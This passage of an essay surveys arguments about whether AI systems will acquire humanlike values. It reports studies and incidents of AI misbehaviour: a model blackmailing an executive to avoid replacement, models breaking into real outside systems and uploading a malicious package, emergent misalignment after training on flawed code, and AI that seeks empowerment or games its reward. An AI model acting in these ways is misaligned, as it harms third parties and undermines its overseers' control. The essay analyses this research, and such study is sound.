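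For motivation, Cannell relies mainly on curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations. An agent with four available actions has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits if each action reliably leads to a different result, and zero if all four lead to the same result, as they might in a locked cell. An agent that seeks empowerment will tend to acquire skills, money and allies whatever else it wants, because these give it more options.

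Cannell thinks this explains even the desire for status. Children discover that their parents' beliefs and moods greatly affect what happens to them, so they learn to influence those moods. Byrnes replies that people often do things that increase their power without understanding why. Someone with a quick temper may benefit because others learn not to provoke him, but that isn't why he gets angry. Byrnes therefore thinks evolution supplied many separate drives that roughly track empowerment, including one for status. Cannell answers that infants learn to control their limbs through a general learning signal, and that the same signal could teach them to influence other people.

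The two also disagree about why people like pictures of landscapes. Byrnes suspects a simple innate response to visual features that once marked good places to live, while Cannell thinks people look at whatever offers new information. Byrnes says the same view of a river from a window offers almost no new information after three years, but Cannell points to the changing light and weather. Neither theory makes predictions precise enough for surveys of taste in art to settle the disagreement.

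Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised a related difficulty in 2022 for the idea that values are innate. A person's concept of death forms somewhere in a network of billions of neurons. The genome can't specify where, so it can't directly wire that concept to fear, and the same goes for any value that depends on learned concepts. This is a serious objection to the view that evolution installed human values as finished modules, which is close to the view Yudkowsky took from Tooby and Cosmides. It is much less of a problem for Byrnes, who starts from the same difficulty and proposes Thought Assessors to solve it. Cannell similarly proposes that crude innate detectors help the brain find the learned concepts that match them.

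In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly (2017) defend the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky criticises. They argue that if engineers copy the brain's essential computations, human behaviour is a sensible guide to what the resulting AGI will do. They also doubt that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, because drives such as curiosity and the desire for company shape how a mind develops. They recommend giving AGI social drives, good role models, and rewards that weaken once it has had enough of them, as food becomes less rewarding after a meal. Rewards of this kind would give an AGI less reason to pursue one goal without limit, such as filling the world with paperclips.

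Their argument is reasonable for a design that includes the drives, but engineers could copy the brain's way of learning and leave out most of the drives. The need for company might be essential to intelligence, though Byrnes's examples suggest compassion isn't. One of the four authors later wrote that he no longer thinks this approach is adequate. He considers human social instincts hard to reverse-engineer, and points out that people behave well partly because of the society around them, which wouldn't constrain an AGI in the same way.

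Byrnes and Cannell agree on more than their starting points suggest. In an online exchange, Cannell said he used "values" to mean long-term goals, such as saving the world or becoming rich, which people mostly pick up from their culture. Byrnes had meant the drives underlying those goals. Cannell agreed that a capable AGI could lack empathy altogether, and regretted that some researchers don't seem to care about building it in. He also considers an AGI driven only by empowerment obviously dangerous, since it would seek power for itself.

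Even Cannell doesn't expect a human upbringing to be enough to give an AGI human values. He thinks an AGI raised among people would learn what they want as part of learning to predict them, but that its makers would still have to connect this knowledge to its motives. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky than his talk of anthropomorphic AI implies.

They still disagree about how hard the missing part would be to build. Byrnes roughly guesses that human social instincts consist of about 30 innate reactions, and he guesses that Cannell would say about five. But Cannell found it reasonable that a full description of a person's innate rewards might take thousands of lines of pseudocode. If a handful of reactions produced most of human kindness, Yudkowsky would be right that kindness needs special machinery but would probably have overestimated how much.

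### Supplying social drives on purpose

Some prominent AI researchers already want to build such drives into AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain control. He argued that trying to keep it permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being holds sway over a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. In his comparison, AI would be the mother and humans the baby (Fortune, 2025).

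Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years, which he called "objective-driven AI". Developers would hardwire an AI's objectives and guardrails so that it could act only to complete the tasks people gave it. Two of the guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, which he compared to animal instincts. His proposal differs from Hinton's more than he suggested, because a mother cares for her baby without obeying it.

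Both men accept Yudkowsky's main point, that somebody has to put the drives in deliberately. But the terms "maternal instinct" and "empathy" describe the result they want without specifying what would produce it. For a maternal instinct, the designers would have to specify who counts as the baby, what is good for it, and when the AI may overrule it. Human mothers overrule babies constantly, and most adults wouldn't want a machine to treat them that way.

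Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes what engineers would need to give an AGI such drives. The AGI would have to form concepts of human emotions and apply them when it noticed or thought about a person. Its programmers would have to find those concepts inside the trained system and label them, and the AGI's thoughts about people's emotions would have to trigger rewards. Engineers can already build detectors for faces and speech, but Byrnes knows of no comprehensive model of human emotions and doesn't expect one soon.

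He would start with two of the rewards he thinks operate in people. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward makes people enjoy the thought that those they admire think well of them, and he believes it develops into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the human pleasure in seeing enemies suffer.

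Either reward could go badly wrong in a powerful AGI. With only Sympathy Reward, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, since that would make them feel good. An AGI that craved approval might brainwash people into adoring it. An AGI's sympathy might also extend to the wrong things, so that it ignored humans or spent resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes hopes the two rewards, at the right strengths, could restrain each other, but he doesn't know what those strengths are.

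He also worries that human decency may depend on people having roughly equal power. Someone tempted to lie can usually imagine getting caught, whereas a superintelligence might be certain it never would be. Byrnes thinks pride in one's honesty could survive without that fear, since people sometimes refuse to lie even when nobody would mind. But he expects this only if the drives are set up in a particular way, and he hasn't yet worked out all the details of how it happens in humans.

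## Evidence from AI systems trained on human data

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building love into machines long before Hinton spoke of maternal instincts. In a 2001 article, he suggested that engineers first train a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned ability into a far more intelligent machine as its innate emotion, so that detecting human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done.

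In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky uses this proposal as an example of code that runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers expected. A network that has learned to tell smiles from frowns might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. He asks whether a superintelligence rewarded by that network would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

### The galaxy of smiling faces

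After reading the draft, Hibbard (2006) objected on a mailing list that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that read faces better than people do and wouldn't mistake a molecular smiley face for a human face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell the two apart.

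Yudkowsky answered that nobody gives the AI its code to review and reject if the code does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. If its reward comes from a recogniser that scores molecular smileys as smiles, the AI has no separate copy of the programmers' intentions to check this against. Its trainers couldn't correct the mistake early on, because a young AI can't make molecular smileys and so is never penalised for making them. By the time it can, the reward from a vast number of tiny smiles will far outweigh the frowns of a few programmers.

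Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), explains why training examples can't settle what counts as a smile. If an image has four pixels, each black or white, there are 2^4 = 16 possible images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the images, 2^6 = 64 of those ways still fit every label. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them. Which sorting a system learns from the labels depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that bias to match a human's.

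He adds that even a perfect recogniser of smiles would lead to disaster. The AI would behave well while pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles. Once it had better technology, it could wire someone's face into a permanent smile and make copies. Hibbard had revised his plan in 2004 so that human agreement would keep updating the machine's idea of happiness, but Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI would manufacture the agreement.

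Hibbard was right about recognition. Current AI systems can easily tell a molecule shaped like a smiley face from a happy person, and they learned this from a tiny fraction of all possible examples. But accurate recognition doesn't resolve the objection about permanent smiles, in which the machine classifies everything correctly and the problem is the reward itself.

### Knowing values and caring about them

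None of Yudkowsky's four texts considers a mind that learned mostly from human writing, as a language model does. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant and to refuse harmful requests.

Training AI systems on human writing reopened the question of whether they would have humanlike values, because people's writing is full of their values. A system needs some internal representation of jealousy to predict how a jealous husband in a novel will behave. The old databases that Yudkowsky mocked held the word "apple" and little else, whereas a language model learns how millions of people use the word. It may therefore acquire some of the machinery that gives the word its meaning, as well as the word itself, which Yudkowsky compared to a lever.

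But it's possible to know a value without being motivated by it. A historian can learn exactly which acts a medieval monk considered sinful and still commit them. The psychopaths in Byrnes's argument are another example.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models nonetheless count against the older worry. He accepted that Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But he recalled that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had also said it would be hard to give a machine an explicit function that scores outcomes roughly as people would. OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed close to providing such a function, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

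One of Barnett's examples is Yudkowsky's story of a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does it by throwing her out. Another is Nate Soares's comparison of AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its only instruction is to fill a cauldron. GPT-4, by contrast, mostly did what its users meant. Barnett claimed only that people had solved, or nearly solved, a problem that Yudkowsky's side had expected to be difficult, not that GPT-4 cared about its users.

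In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions was a different and much easier task. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

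Both Yudkowsky and Barnett can find support in the old texts. In his 2006 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky already separated what an AI knows from what it pursues. Yet *Magical Categories* calls the real problem "one of communication" and doubts that any training data could convey a category such as "good". That is very close to the difficulty Barnett describes, and language models have made it look smaller. One possible support for the old argument was that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI that had grown up with little exposure to it. Soares conceded that this doesn't apply to language models. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, said that the two of them hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

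It is less clear how much this helps. One commenter objected that a programmer could always have told an AI to telephone a random person and ask what was good, but nobody considered that a solution. Another answered that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model's knowledge could be part of the AI that makes the decisions. A third argued that better understanding makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. The answer depends on whether training makes good goals easier to reach than the alternatives.

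Yudkowsky called language models a small reason for optimism, because an AI might reason in sentences that people can read. He also said he would want to put something like a willingness to accept correction into an AI's preferences, but he thought human writing didn't teach this because humans don't have that value. A reader pointed out that people discuss the idea constantly.

### Bad code and bad characters

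Experiments since 2025 have tested how further training affects a model's apparent values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, which ordinarily behaves well, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a user's request for coding help with code that has security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers the model recommended that AI enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice to users who said they were bored. Evans, who co-wrote the study, summarises the result as narrow bad behaviour generalising to broader misalignment.

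A comparison model trained on the same insecure code behaved normally. The only difference was that the users in its training data had asked for flawed code for a security class. So the flawed code alone didn't change the model's behaviour elsewhere. The important factor seems to have been the kind of character who would secretly give such code to someone who trusted him.

The model's behaviour is humanlike in that its vices came as a set, roughly as they do in fictional villains. This fits poorly with *Value is Fragile*, which says a mind can have every human value except one. Training on a single fault changed many traits at once, which suggests that good traits might also come together. But the result is poor evidence of humanlike values. A decent programmer who spent a month writing sloppy code wouldn't normally start recommending the enslavement of humanity, and most answers even from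 the altered model weren't misaligned.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500. The outcomes included gifts of money, deaths, and changes in the AI's own situation. They asked about each pair many times, in both orders, to reduce the effect of random answers.

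The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ². In their model, the probability that the AI prefers A to B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher than B's and each variance is 0.5, this probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The model would fit an AI badly if it answered at random, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

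More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and their choices looked more like those of an agent with one consistent set of goals. But some of those goals were disturbing. From GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives, the researchers estimated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

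Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to finding values, but many of them aren't values that people would endorse. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose that exchange rate, so it probably emerged from training unnoticed, as Yudkowsky would expect. A serious weakness of the method is that it forces a choice. A model that would refuse to rank people by nationality in conversation must still pick A or B, and a slight preference repeated over many questions can then look like a strong one. The study shows that the answers are consistent, but not that a model would act on them when it had something to gain or lose.

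### Emotions and personas

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared in ordinary conversations. When a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the fear pattern grew stronger and the calm pattern weaker.

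The researchers then changed the patterns artificially. In one test, an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, and fell to zero when they strengthened the pattern for calm.

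The model therefore has something that works a little like human emotion, because it affects decisions as well as words. It probably learned this by predicting what desperate people do in stories. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have no such machinery unless somebody put it there on purpose. Nobody at Anthropic set out to build desperation, which is a real problem for the strong version of his claim. But resembling people doesn't make an AI safe, since desperate people sometimes commit blackmail. The researchers took no position on whether Claude feels anything, and the experiment couldn't have settled it.

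*The persona selection model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, could explain these results. It proposes that a language model learns to imitate a huge number of characters, real and fictional, as it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The theory explains Betley's result well. A model that learns to sabotage its users' code is learning that the Assistant is the sort of character who would do that, and such characters tend to have other vices.

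If the theory is right, anthropomorphism is a useful way to predict how an AI assistant will behave, and Anthropic recommends using it this way. This contradicts Yudkowsky's advice, but he might accept the reasoning, because it is based on how developers make the system. The theory is about the character, however, and leaves open whether the underlying network has goals of its own and whether the character will survive much heavier training on difficult tasks.

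In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

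The models showed no sign of hatred or resentment in these cases, but they also showed too little concern for the people whose systems were at risk. That fits Yudkowsky's prediction of indifference better than the hope that models absorb human decency. It isn't decisive, because a human contractor who believed he was in an exercise might have explained away the same evidence, but even if the behaviour was humanlike, nobody wanted it.

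### Neither a human nor a machine

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. The supplement's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* warns against anthropomorphism, such as expecting an overworked AI to want revenge. It also warns against the opposite error, "mechanomorphism", the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, for example by carrying out orders blindly like a runaway lawnmower.

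Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because chess took intuition and imagination. In 1996 the computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a move he called "wonderful and extremely human", and it beat him in a match the following year. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and only a crude sense of position, and it found its moves by examining roughly 100 to 200 million positions a second. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be similarly unlike both a person and a simple machine like a lawnmower, and to know exactly what people meant without caring about it.

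*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that training AIs on human text is not reassuring. It compares natural selection with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting every parameter to reduce error. The human genome has only about 3 billion bases, or some 750 megabytes, with which to build a whole brain. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive. The paper argues that the genome had no room for a complete guide to when faking friendship was safe, so the simplest way to make a creature that looked friendly was to make one that really was friendly.

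Gradient descent can store far more information in a model than natural selection can store in a genome. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the supplement discusses, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the size of the human genome. The model can store many separate patterns of friendly conversation without any general friendliness producing them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

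This is their best argument about language models, but some of the experiments count against it. If a model were mainly a huge store of separate patterns, training it on 6,000 examples of bad code should have taught it to write bad code and little else, but its answers about politics and boredom also changed. If a model already contains a detailed idea of a kind person, reusing that idea may be the simplest solution whenever training calls for kindness. They concede in the supplement that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions.

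Yudkowsky and Soares address whether human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts on another page of the supplement, and answer "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They write that monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the whole play, but will still never produce it. They suspect that current models are acquiring odd, shallow drives, which *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares to a squirrel's, and that a superintelligence could inherit a jumble of them. The *Hamlet* comparison works only if humanlike values are a similarly small target, which is disputed.

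### The critics

Quintin Pope, who studies how values form in people and AI systems, disputes the comparison with evolution. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he argues that human values form through fairly simple processes not very different from current deep learning. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through innate drives and the ability to learn. On his view, training a model is more like a person's learning during life than like evolution, and developers control training much more than evolution controlled people's learning. He put the chance of doom at about 5%.

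*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a related point using dogs. Breeders selected animals that behaved well around people, and the resulting dogs mostly behave well. However, the breeders started with wolves, which are social mammals that already formed bonds, and had thousands of years to work with animals that could never outwit them.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI and once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, responded to the book in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. Like Gyges, he says that nobody will build AGI by picking a mind at random. He says developers will make "mind children" that start with some version of human values and are meant to serve at least some humans. He also thinks intelligence and values go together in practice. His evidence is that mammals are cleverer than reptiles and generally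 more compassionate, and that training can influence the values of language models.

Goertzel's point about random minds is fair, but the rest of his argument is weaker. Mammals nurse their young, which gives them a reason to be warm that is unrelated to intelligence. If training can influence a model's values, it can make them worse as well as better. Betley's team turned a well-behaved model into one that sometimes praised enslaving humans, without making it less able to answer the questions. That looks more like evidence that intelligence and values can vary independently. Goertzel also doesn't believe that larger language models will become AGI, so by his own account their good behaviour is only indirect evidence about the systems he hopes to raise well.

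In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri returns to the hope of raising an AI well, imagining one with a loving family and peers to play with. Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable system, the training matters more than the hardware or architecture. A reader replied that a rock raised in a loving family would just sit there, and added that a system learns nothing from its environment until somebody specifies how events turn into rewards. Language models can learn, unlike rocks, but their developers still have to decide what to reward.

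Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers little evidence for its central claim. They run Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer, but their complaint has some merit. If we treat a model's kind behaviour as acting and its unkind behaviour as revealing its real drives, no observation could count as evidence that it is safe. But a commenter who shares much of Yudkowsky's view, replying to an earlier post by Barnett, said he would be more hopeful if developers could make a model that no user could trick into breaking its rules, without relying on extra filters on its inputs and outputs.
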